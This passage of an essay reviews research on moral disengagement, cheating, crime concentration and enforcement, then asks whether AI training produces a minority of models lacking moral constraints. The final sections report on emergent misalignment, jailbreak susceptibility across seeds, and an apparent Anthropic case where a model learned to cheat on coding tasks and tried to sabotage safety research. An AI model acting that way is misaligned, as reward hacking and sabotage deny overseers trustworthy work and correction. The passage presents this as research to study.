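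Some differences between the groups may have existed before anyone joined a team, because people who already believe that murderers deserve to die are probably more willing to carry out executions. One executioner said he would stop if the work went against his morals and the Bible. If that is true, he was acting on his standards rather than evading them, even though his reasons would count as moral justification on Bandura's list.

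The same sentence can be an honest reason or an excuse, which is a general difficulty for the theory. One way to tell them apart is to see whether people accept the argument when it works against them. A trader who thinks clients should check their own figures ought to say the same after losing money by not checking someone else's. Researchers can also add or remove an excuse while keeping the temptation the same, and see whether people behave differently.

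### Cheating a little

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a theory they called self-concept maintenance. According to the theory, people want to profit from cheating but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves that way. Small amounts of cheating are easier to excuse, so the theory predicts that many people will cheat a little and few will cheat as much as they can.

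The theory also predicts that people will cheat less when something makes them think about honesty. Mazar and colleagues tested this by asking students either to recall the Ten Commandments or to list ten books they had read at school. The students then had four minutes to search up to 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Two randomly chosen students would receive $10 for each grid they said they had solved. Half the students tore out and kept the page with their work, so nobody could check their claims.

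| Task beforehand | Average solved, work checked | Average claimed, work not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling ten books | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments | 3.12 | 2.77 |

In the original experiment, recalling the Ten Commandments seemed to eliminate cheating. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, using a procedure the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, students who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after listing books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), whereas in the original experiment they claimed 1.45 fewer. A reminder of this kind evidently has little or no effect.

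In a related 2012 paper, Mazar, Ariely and three others reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers and two colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2020. The following year Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, presented evidence that somebody had fabricated the data for one of the experiments, in which drivers reported their mileage to a car insurer. The journal then retracted the paper. Ariely, who had supplied those data, denied fabricating them.

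The theory does not depend on moral reminders working, because its main claim is that people limit their own cheating. Verschuere and colleagues cite a study in which the average reported die roll was 3.63, only slightly above the honest average of 3.5, but the same average would result if about 5% of people always claimed a six and everyone else told the truth. The die-roll studies described earlier are better evidence, because some students falsely claimed four francs when they could have claimed five, and higher stakes barely increased lying.

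But a wish to look honest to others could also explain those results, so someone who cheats a little may be protecting their reputation, their self-image or both. To separate these motives, researchers need to study excuses that make an act feel better without making it look better to others.

### Avoiding information and bending rules

In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, people could choose not to know whether they were harming someone. In the basic version, players could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Of these players, 74% chose the equal split.

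In the other version, the player still chose between $6 and $5 but did not know which choice was better for the stranger. Half the time the amounts were the same as before. The other half, the stranger's amounts were reversed, so taking $6 was best for both. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not click. When the amounts were the same as before, so that taking $6 left the stranger with $1, only about 38% of players chose the equal split of $5 each.

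A player who cared only about money would take $6 in both versions, and one firmly committed to fairness would click the button. The drop from 74% to 38% suggests that roughly a third of people behave fairly when they know the consequences but prefer not to find out. The groups were small, with 19 players in the basic version and 16 in the comparable part of the other, so the true share could be quite different. However, in 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this type, with more than 6,500 participants in total, and found that 40% avoided the information. Being able to remain ignorant lowered the share of generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Some of those who do not click may just be inattentive, and would have behaved better if they had been shown the facts.

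Shaul Shalvi and colleagues tested a different kind of excuse in 2011. Participants rolled a die under a cup with a small hole in the lid, so only they could see the result, and they earned more for reporting higher numbers. The researchers told them to report the first roll, but then to roll a few more times to check that the die was fair. The later rolls did not change the rule or the chance of being caught.

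People lied more when they could see extra rolls. Their reports looked much as if each person had reported the best of three rolls. With fair dice, the best of three is a six 42% of the time and averages 4.96, whereas a single roll is a six 17% of the time. In a further experiment, people judged a lie less harshly if the liar had seen the reported number on a later roll. Concern for reputation does not easily explain the extra lying, because the researchers could not see any of the rolls. Participants seem to have found it easier to report a six they had seen than one they had to invent.

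### How small violations grow

Bandura thought that excuses usually turn a considerate person cruel gradually. People begin with acts that cause them only mild discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they go on to worse acts. A trader might first round a figure up, then leave out a bad month, and later send a client false accounts.

In 2015, David Welsh and colleagues gave participants problem-solving tasks in three rounds. In one experiment, one group was paid 25 cents per solved problem in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group could earn nothing until the third round, when it was also paid $2.50 per problem. About 60% of the first group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30% of the second. The researchers found that moral disengagement helped to explain the difference. But participants who had cheated for small sums had also learned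 that nobody objected, which would encourage a purely calculating person too.

In 2016, Neil Garrett, Ariely and two others tested whether lying becomes emotionally easier with repetition. They had 80 people advise a partner about the amount of money in a jar of pennies. People's lies grew over the course of the experiment when they could gain by misleading their partner, but not when only the partner stood to gain. The researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants and found that the amygdala's response to lying weakened over time. A larger drop in this response tended to be followed by a larger increase in the next lie.

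This fits Bandura's idea that discomfort fades, although the amygdala responds to many things besides discomfort, and 25 people is a small sample for a scanning study. Lies do not always grow with practice, since repeated die-roll tasks gave mixed results. Repetition probably matters more when each step is only a little worse than the last, as in the experiment by Welsh and colleagues.

### Why societies adopt rigid rules

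If people are so good at finding exceptions for themselves, a rule that allows none can protect against this. But a rigid rule sometimes requires pointless behavior, such as waiting at a red light on an empty road. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* to work out when the protection outweighs this drawback.

For example, two flatmates who share the cleaning could agree that each will clean when it seems fair, which spares anyone who is ill or overworked. But neither can tell whether the other is really overworked or just lazy. With a fixed rota, anyone who does not clean on their day has plainly broken the agreement.

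In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to something like the cleaning, and others then decide whether to trust them. People differ in patience, meaning how much they value a later gain compared with an immediate one. Under a flexible rule, someone who is not in difficulty will still contribute if

patience ≥ cost of contributing ÷ (value of being trusted × chance that a false excuse fails)

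Suppose that the effort of cleaning counts as 5, trust is worth 20, and a false excuse fails 60% of the time under a flexible rule. A person will then clean only if they value later gains at more than 5 ÷ (20 × 0.6), or about 42%, of immediate ones. Under a rigid rule no excuse works, so this threshold falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A person who values later gains at 30% of immediate ones would therefore make an excuse under the flexible rule but clean under the rigid one.

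The rigid rule is also wasteful. Suppose illness raises the burden of cleaning to 20, while a clean flat is worth only 7.5 to the other person. Some very patient people will clean anyway to protect their reputation, and each time they do, the pair loses 12.5 overall. Flexible rules are therefore better when most people are patient and false excuses usually fail. When people are impatient and excuses are easy to fake, a claim of hardship is no longer evidence that someone deserves trust, and only the rigid rule can sustain cooperation, though neither rule works if impatience is extreme.

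Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that rules will be more rigid among strangers than among friends, and will make less allowance for conditions that are hard to verify. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while those in early pregnancy rarely do, even though their needs are comparable. The paper offers such examples but no new data. Its account is compatible with other explanations of rigid rules, for instance that simple rules are easier to remember and enforce.

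The people in this model have no conscience and make excuses to fool others, whereas Bandura's theory and self-concept maintenance are about people who also need to satisfy themselves. A clear rule may help these people too, because they would find it harder to persuade themselves that "never borrow from the till" allows a small loan than that "borrow only when reasonable" does. But Shalvi's participants had a clear rule to report the first roll, and many seem to have reported a later one anyway. People can also use moral justification to set aside a rigid rule, as when the trader sends a false fax to save colleagues' jobs.

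### Excuses compared with a missing constraint

A person who has no constraint against harming a client needs an excuse only for other people. Needing to excuse the harm to oneself suggests that one still holds some standard. Such a person accepts that fraud is wrong but defines it too narrowly, or makes an exception for one fraudulent fax.

If people who morally disengage, or excuse their own wrongdoing, still have a conscience, they should be able to feel guilty once the excuse stops convincing them. Ogunfowora and colleagues found some evidence of this in workplaces. Before misconduct, people who disengaged more expected to feel less guilt, but after misconduct, disengagement was associated with more guilt and shame. That would be surprising if most of them had no conscience. Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, propose that people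 make excuses again when they learn what harm they have done, to cope with those feelings. In that case, guilt causes some of the disengagement that researchers measure.

The two failures also respond to different changes in the situation. If the trader were told exactly how much the client would lose and had to sign under the figures, with the chance of punishment unchanged, one who had relied on vague consequences and shared responsibility might refuse, while a purely calculating trader would still send the fax. In Dana's basic game, 26% of players took the $6 even though they could see what it cost the stranger, so more information would not have helped.

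Distress at breaking a moral constraint can fade with time. A guard at San Quentin said that thoughts of the executions used to trouble him at home, but that it eventually became "just another job". Another executioner was disturbed to notice the same change in himself, which suggests that he still held the standard even though the act no longer upset him. If someone stops being disturbed even by this change, an observer may be unable to tell them from a person who never had the constraint.

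## How societies contain a rule-breaking minority

Containment means using detection, sanctions and exclusion to limit the harm that rule-breakers do, without changing their motives. Neighbours, employers and courts often cannot tell whether a thief found an excuse for stealing or never had a conscience, but they can protect themselves without knowing. The difference also matters little to the victim.

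### A few people commit most serious crime

Minor rule-breaking is common. *Percentage of population found guilty of offences* (Jonasson and Lindström, 2025) covers people born between 1958 and 2007 who lived in Sweden at age 15. By the end of 2023, 29.7% of the men and 10.3% of the women had been found guilty, often of theft or a traffic offence. Only 2.3% of the whole group had been sentenced to prison. The youngest were still teenagers, so the lifetime figures will be higher.

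Violent crime is much more concentrated. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, traced the records of 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By 2004, 3.9% had at least one conviction for a violent crime. The 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of all the convictions, and the 0.1% with 11 or more accounted for 19.8%.

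Earlier American research found something similar for juvenile crime in general. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990) reported in *Chronic Juvenile Offender* that among boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, the 6% with five or more arrests committed 51% of the offences. Among those born there in 1958, the figures were 7.5% and 61%.

Some concentration of convictions would arise by chance even if everyone were equally prone to violence. If the Swedish convictions had fallen on people at random, about 350 people would have had three or more, but 24,342 did. The share of people reconvicted also rose with each conviction, from 44% after the first to 59% after the second and 68% after the third. This may be because the more violent people remain in the count at each step, but a criminal record also makes it harder to find work and attracts police attention.

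These persistent offenders are not all people with psychopathy. Among those with 11 or more violent convictions, hospitals had diagnosed 22% with a personality disorder of some kind and 60% with a substance use disorder, compared with 0.4% and 1.6% of people with no violent convictions. Hospital records miss many cases, but drugs and alcohol clearly play a large part.

Containment is feasible because a few people commit much of the violent crime, so restraining them can prevent a lot of harm. Falk and colleagues calculate that stopping every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 53% of violent crime convictions by acting on 1% of the population. But courts can identify this 1% only after several crimes. The group also includes only people who were caught, so it may miss careful offenders.

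### Reputation, exclusion and revenge

People contained cheats long before there were police. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) distinguishes three ways of doing so. A victim can stop dealing with the cheat, warn others to stay away, or take revenge. Chinese clans traditionally excluded offenders from future dealings, while the moral code of Pashtun tribes demands violent revenge for dishonesty.

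Walking away from a cheat is usually in the victim's own interest. Warning others is less clearly so, because it takes effort and mostly benefits other people, and revenge can be dangerous. A society that relies on warnings or revenge therefore has to give people a reason to act. Otto argues that culture supplies this reason. For example, where people believe that a victim who fails to respond loses honour, revenge restores the victim's standing. Data on 128 preindustrial societies and on 272 present-day regions in 46 countries fit this account, but the data are correlational, and other differences between societies could explain the results.

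Exclusion can be severe. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. Exclusion enforces whatever norm the group holds, which in this case was loyalty to the strike. It works best when people cannot easily leave, since a swindler who moves to a new town every year can escape a bad reputation.

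### Punishment by peers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would pay to punish cheats. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member.

If everyone contributes everything, each member earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one student keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that student earns 44 and the others earn 24. A student therefore earns more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do.

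Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to reduce one another's earnings. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others changed every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
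| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students paid to punish free riders, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the average. In fixed groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. A purely selfish student would never pay to punish a stranger, and would know that other selfish students wouldn't either. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat credible even when punishing brings no material benefit.

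A few people can determine what everyone in a group does. Without punishment, conditional cooperators can respond to a selfish member only by contributing less themselves, so a selfish minority can make cooperation collapse across the whole group. If a minority is willing to punish at a personal loss, contributing can become the better choice for selfish members too, and the conditional cooperators then have a reason to continue.

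Peer punishment can also fall on people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 groups around the world. Each token a player spent on punishment removed three from the player being punished. In some cities, students punished people who matched or exceeded their own contribution about as heavily as they punished free riders.

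| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 groups, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions. Revenge is a likely reason. Students did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed a lot. Those who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to punish high contributors more in the next round.

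Such punishment was harsher in countries where people trusted the police and courts less and were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare-dodging. The students were not a representative sample of their countries, and the link does not prove that weak courts cause revenge. But the link is evidence against the idea that peer punishment can replace the law where the law is weak. Herrmann and colleagues think peer punishment and the law work best together, and that the damage done by revenge is one reason modern states took over punishment.

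### Police, courts and divided powers

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on crime that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence, and that lengthening already long sentences deters few additional crimes. These findings conflict with the formula for expected punishment given earlier, under which doubling the penalty should deter a calculating person as much as doubling the chance of detection.

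Impatience may explain part of this. Suppose a man cares 20% less about each year than about the one before. Doubling his sentence from five years to ten then makes it seem only about a third worse, because the extra years are far away. Doubling his chance of being caught still doubles the expected punishment. Many offenders also have little idea what the sentence for a crime is.

In the 1990s, California and several other US states adopted "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Falk and colleagues note that the laws' effect is hard to establish. Supporters say that crime would have risen without them. The laws also covered non-violent offences, so they applied to many more people than the small group responsible for most violence. Prison can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because it keeps offenders away from the public, but the reduction is smaller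 when the prisoner would have committed few crimes if free.

Officials can break rules too, and states try to contain them by dividing powers. The protection this gives depends on the officials' independence as much as on their number. Suppose that stealing from a public fund requires the help of the official who approves payments, the one who makes them, and the auditor. If 1% of officials are corrupt and these three are chosen independently, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in a million. If a corrupt minister picks all three from among friends, dividing the powers offers almost no protection.

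### A tipping point

Punishment takes time and money, so a society can sanction only so many people at once. Consider a town of 1,000 people whose police know who breaks a certain rule and can sanction 20 people a week. Some residents break the rule whatever the risk. Another 300 are conditional rule-followers, who keep it only while violators face at least a 50% chance of a sanction. The rest always keep it.

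| Violators this week | Chance of a sanction | What the 300 do | Violators next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keep the rule | 10 |
| 40 | 50% | Keep the rule | 40 |
| 41 | 49% | Break the rule | 341 |
| 341 | 6% | Break the rule | 341 |

The town contains ten violators easily and 40 just barely. With one more, the chance of a sanction falls below 50%, and the 300 conditional followers also start breaking the rules. If the police had been able to sanction one more person a week, they would have prevented this collapse. Afterwards, they would have to sanction 171 people a week to bring the chance back to 50%.

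The police might regain control with less effort by concentrating on one neighbourhood at a time. If 40 of the violators live in one neighbourhood and the police announce that they will act only there, each of the 40 again faces a 50% chance of punishment. The conditional followers among them go back to keeping the rule, and the police can move to the next neighbourhood, provided that people in the first believe the police would return if violations resumed.

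Real people have different thresholds and misjudge the odds, so compliance would usually fall more gradually. But if a society can punish only a limited number of violators, each new one beyond that number makes breaking the rule safer for the others.

### Six conditions for containment

The example suggests that containment works best when rule-breakers are few, act separately, have no more power than the people around them, can be identified, can be stopped before they do irreversible harm, and do not control enforcement. Each of these conditions has failed in practice.

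Under Prohibition, there were too many rule-breakers to contain. From 1920 to 1933, US law banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol, but millions of people kept buying it, and the federal government had only a few thousand agents to stop the trade.

Even when violations are rare on average, they can overwhelm the police if they happen at the same time. Suppose 200 people in the town each break the rule one week in 20. If they choose their weeks independently, there will be about ten violators a week and almost never more than 20. If all 200 choose the same week, the chance of a sanction falls to 10%, although each person breaks the rule no more often than before. Something like this happened during the New York blackout of July 1977, when looters and vandals damaged more than 1,600 shops in about a day. The police made over 3,000 arrests but could not respond everywhere at once.

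Some rule-breakers are too powerful to punish. In October 2019, Mexican security forces in the city of Culiacán captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Hundreds of gunmen took over parts of the city, and the government released him the same day. The authorities had identified and caught him, but holding him would have led to more deaths than they were willing to risk.

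Neither a bad reputation nor the threat of prison can contain someone whom nobody suspects. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, escaped detection for more than 20 years. A public inquiry found that he had killed 215 of his patients, many of them elderly, before his arrest in 1998. The deaths seemed natural, and he signed many of the death certificates himself.

In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Punishment can limit how much a shoplifter steals because each theft does little harm and somebody can step in before the next one. It cannot prevent a single act that kills everyone, including the person responsible. Preventing such acts depends on screening people beforehand or making sure that nobody can act alone. Many airlines responded to the crash by requiring two people in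 the cockpit at all times.

### Leaders who control enforcement

A rule-breaker who commands the police can turn the means of containment against other people. Soviet records show more than 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, during Stalin's Great Terror. Even running the secret police did not protect its chiefs from him. Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, who headed it in turn during the 1930s, were both executed.

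David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that several of the worst dictators, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, had strongly malevolent traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism). This is plausible, but nobody gave these men a personality test, so biographers have to infer the traits largely from the cruelty the traits are supposed to explain. A leader can also be both callous and sincere. Stalin risked prison and exile for communism before he had any power, and sincere belief in a cause provides a moral justification for cruelty.

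There is some evidence that such people are drawn to power. In a 2019 study, people who scored higher on all four of these traits reported a stronger desire for power. In 2022, Maier and colleagues asked candidates for German state parliaments six questions about the dark factor of personality, the tendency to pursue one's own benefit at others' expense. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than German students had in other research. This comparison is rough because candidates and students differ in age and much else.

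People who want power do not always get it. The study of 203 managers described earlier found no relation between psychopathy and rank, and colleagues often notice and dislike manipulative people. The selection of leaders may work differently in a dictatorship or a civil war, where ruthlessness helps a person survive and voters cannot remove a bad leader.

A country can eventually end up with a malevolent leader even if it doesn't favour such people. If 1% of leaders would abuse complete control of the police and courts, and a new leader takes over every five years, the chance of at least one such leader in a century is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). If 5% would, the chance is 64%. Elections, term limits and independent courts can keep even a bad leader from having complete control, but only if soldiers, judges and election officials refuse to help a leader who ignores these limits.

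### Willing enforcers

Steven Byrnes thinks this willingness matters more than the design of institutions. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he imagines trying to build a society on the assumption that anyone might be a thief or a traitor. A householder could not trust an alarm company, because its installer might be working with burglars. The company's reputation would not help, since the people vouching for it might be part of the plot. The same suspicion would apply to whoever counts the votes, guards the weapons and writes the software that collects taxes. Byrnes thinks it would be hopeless to run a whole country this way.

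Byrnes argues that real institutions work because almost everyone, up to about 99% of people, takes pride in following norms and is willing to spend effort punishing those who do not. He says this makes it hard but possible to keep 99% of police officers and judges honest, and the honest ones can find and remove most of the others. He adds that well-run institutions are still vulnerable to competent sociopaths, and that attempts at nation-building have shown that a good constitution cannot quickly make a corrupt society honest.

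Punishment experiments support much of this. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students paid to punish strangers though they had nothing to gain by it. Herrmann and colleagues used the same rules everywhere, but the option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston and didn't raise them in Athens. Evidently, how people used punishment mattered as much as whether it was available.

The figure of 99% is harder to defend. Byrnes offers it as a rough estimate, and in the traffic-light experiments only about a fifth of people said they would keep a pointless rule whatever others did. More people would presumably keep the rules against bribery or murder in the same circumstances. But if many police officers and judges are honest only because their colleagues are, the 99% could fall quickly once corruption became common, as compliance did in the town of 1,000.

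Byrnes is right that checks and balances cannot replace honest officials, but they can make honest officials much more effective. If 1% of officials are corrupt, requiring three independent officials instead of one cuts the risk to the public fund in the example from one in a hundred to one in a million. If half are corrupt, the risk falls only from one in two to one in eight.

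## Whether AI training produces a comparable spread

If 1% of officials are corrupt, one official in a hundred differs from the rest. To apply a similar figure to AI, one first has to decide what counts as an individual. There are at least four candidates, and 1% means something different for each.

### What corresponds to one person

| Counterpart of one person | What a 1% failure rate would mean |
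|---|---|
| A training run | If a developer trained 100 models with the same recipe, one would lack the constraint |
| A model version | One release in 100 would lack it, with a different recipe behind each release |
| A persona | One in 100 of the characters a model can play would lack it |
| A single conversation | Every model would break the constraint in one conversation in 100 |

A training run is the closest counterpart to growing up, because that is when a model would acquire a moral constraint. On this reading, a developer who trains and releases a single model faces a 1% chance that every copy lacks the constraint. Testing that model thoroughly would reveal little about how other runs of the same training recipe would have turned out.

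If a single conversation is the counterpart of a person, every model fails some of the time, and tests should show it. At a failure rate of 1% of conversations, 300 test conversations would include at least one failure 95% of the time, provided the tests resembled real use. Variation between conversations is more like variation in one person's conduct on different occasions than like a difference between people, and circumstances matter in the same way. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models office-style computing tasks and then added complications, such as an email in which a friend of the user asked for a different password from the one the user had chosen. The average share of tasks done correctly fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, although each model's weights stayed the same. Some complications, such as an error message that left unclear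 whether an action had gone through, tested competence more than restraint.

A persona is the character a language model plays, usually that of a helpful assistant. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026 that most sophisticated agency in current models probably works through personas. In one experiment, his team gave a model a little extra training on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his tastes in soup and music. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, though none identified him. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, which the extra training data had not mentioned. If one set of weights can produce characters with such different values, counting each model as one individual would miss much of the variation.

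Model versions are the easiest to compare, because developers release them. But developers usually change the data, rewards and model size between releases, so differences between versions are like differences between people from different families. The argument from human variation is mainly about training runs, which are the hardest to study because few developers can afford to train a large model twice with the same recipe.

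### The objection from different innate drives

When critics of the optimistic argument object that the process that gives most people a conscience leaves some with little or none, they assume that everyone went through the same process. Twin studies attribute at least half of the variation in callous-unemotional traits to genes. Steven Byrnes compares the brain to a reinforcement learning system in which genes build the reward function. On that comparison, a child born with a weaker reaction to other people's tears learns from a different reward function than most children do.

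If that is right, human variation shows that different innate drives lead to different values, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that one fixed set-up sometimes fails by chance. A developer who found a reward function that worked could keep using it, whereas every human child except an identical twin starts with a new mixture of genes.

This is the best objection to using human variation as evidence about AI, though it simplifies what genes do. They may also affect what a child notices, how fast the child learns and how other people respond. Fearless children, for example, tend to receive more punishment. Comparing identical twins avoids the need to separate these effects, and the differences between such twins are the nearest human counterpart to chance differences between training runs.

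Geneticists often describe yes-or-no conditions with a threshold model. Everybody has a liability, which combines all the causes of the condition and follows a bell curve, and people above a threshold have the condition. For a prevalence of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Suppose that the liabilities of identical twins correlate 0.5. Among a million pairs of twins, one would expect:

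| Twins above the threshold | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | about 1,300 |
| Only one | about 17,400 |
| Neither | about 981,300 |

If one twin is above the threshold, the other has about a 13% chance of being above it too. That is 13 times the population rate, but 87% of these co-twins are still below the threshold. The chance rises to 22% with a correlation of 0.65, which Tomlinson and colleagues found for callous-unemotional scores in British seven-year-olds.

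The 13% describes set-ups that have already failed once, so it is not the failure rate of a typical set-up. To find the rate for a particular set-up, one can split liability into a part that twins share and a part they do not, each with half the variance. If the shared part is *s* standard deviations above average, the chance of crossing the threshold is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.29 − *s*.

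| Shared liability of the set-up | Share of repeats that cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 1.1% |
| 2 above | 9.9% |
| 3 above | 39% |

A prevalence of 1% is therefore compatible with most set-ups hardly ever failing and a few failing often. The calculation partly supports the objection, since most of the risk comes from those few set-ups. But it also shows that chance can matter a good deal within one of them.

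The statistical model calculates how often twins fall on the same side of a cutoff, given an input correlation between their scores. It does not measure how much of psychopathy is due to luck, because questionnaire errors also make twins' scores differ. Two training runs with the same recipe usually use the same text, so they may resemble each other more than twins do. The correlation for AI has to be estimated from repeated training runs.

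### Runs that differ by chance

A number called the seed determines the random parts of a training run, so researchers can repeat the same training procedure with a different seed and see what changes.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) taught a small language model arithmetic by reinforcement learning. Each multiple-choice question came with four answers and a hint that another person had suggested one of them. The researchers rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. They varied how often the hints were right, ran each condition with three seeds, and then tested the models with wrong hints.

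| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Runs with the same recipe ended with opposite habits. Models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so following hints was not the only way to earn reward. But a result of two runs out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Each seed also drew its own set of training questions, so the runs differed in more than their random starting point. Trusting a wrong hint also isn't a moral failing, though the trainers never meant to reward it.

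Soubki and colleagues explain the habit with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Give each possible response a score *s* of 1 if it has some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and 0 if it does not. Let *w* be the factor by which one step of training multiplies the probability of that response. Then:

change in how common the trait is = covariance of *w* and *s*

If 40% of responses agree with the hint and a training step makes these responses 1.1 times as likely on average, the share rises to 44%. The covariance is 0.04, equal to this 4-point rise. Hints that are right a quarter of the time are no better than guessing among four answers, so agreeing with them brings no extra reward. When hints are right more often, a model that is still bad at arithmetic gets more reward by agreeing, and agreement can become more common.

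This makes the comparison between natural selection and AI training more exact, since both can spread a trait that accompanies success without causing it. However, the equation only divides a change into parts after it has happened, and does not predict which of three training runs will go wrong.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests. They attributed 49% of the variation to the training data, 32% to the pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) and 19% to the seed of the later safety training. About half of the variation therefore came from differences between training runs that used the same data. The margins of error are wide, and the percentages do not show how much the models differed.

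Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different random seeds. The larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, but the smaller models' predictions never did. Whether this extends to conduct is uncertain, because two models could predict ordinary text almost identically and still differ in the rare situations where breaking a rule would benefit them.

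### Not knowing which set-up one has

Critics can accept the objection about genes but reply that developers do not know which set-up they have chosen. A developer who has trained one good model cannot tell whether the training recipe fails once in 2,000 runs or four times in ten. A change that looks harmless might also move the recipe from one row of the table to another.

The best-known example of a small change with wide effects is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers praised Nazis or recommended harm. The original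 model almost never gave misaligned answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, because the same code was then an honest answer.

Evans argues that the training changes the assistant's character. The text that models learn from contains few people who secretly sabotage code but are otherwise kind, so a generally malicious assistant fits the examples of sabotage more easily. He says this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

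Other narrow training sets have had similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on narrow material about medicine, finance or sports, using 168 prompts on other subjects. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of their answers were misaligned, so each model still behaved acceptably most of the time. It is hard to imagine a person having a bad character in some answers and not in others, which is one reason to be careful about treating a model as the counterpart of a person.

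It is less clear how reliably narrow training produces this result. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often avoided the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more brittle than earlier work suggested, and raises the possibility that features of the training data and the tests account for part of it. On the other hand, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow training set and found no runs that learned the task equally well while staying much better aligned. In that experiment, the outcome seems to have depended more on the set-up than on chance, as the objection about genes would predict.

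Lulla and colleagues trained leading language models on standard Dark Triad questionnaires to push them towards a bad character. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items changed how the models behaved on tests outside the training, including moral dilemmas. The changes resembled the differences the team had found between people with high and low Dark Triad scores.

This shows how close a dark persona can be to an ordinary one in a language model. It does not show how often normal training would produce one, because the researchers set out to create it. The resemblance to people is also less surprising because models learn from text in which people describe callous and manipulative characters. The speed of the change, after only 36 answers, has no human parallel.

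All of these experiments except Soubki's and Chang's trained a model to imitate examples, whereas the argument is about training driven by outcomes. Evans describes a closer case, in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model became misaligned more broadly, and it tried to sabotage real safety research when the researchers had it help.

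### Differences between released models

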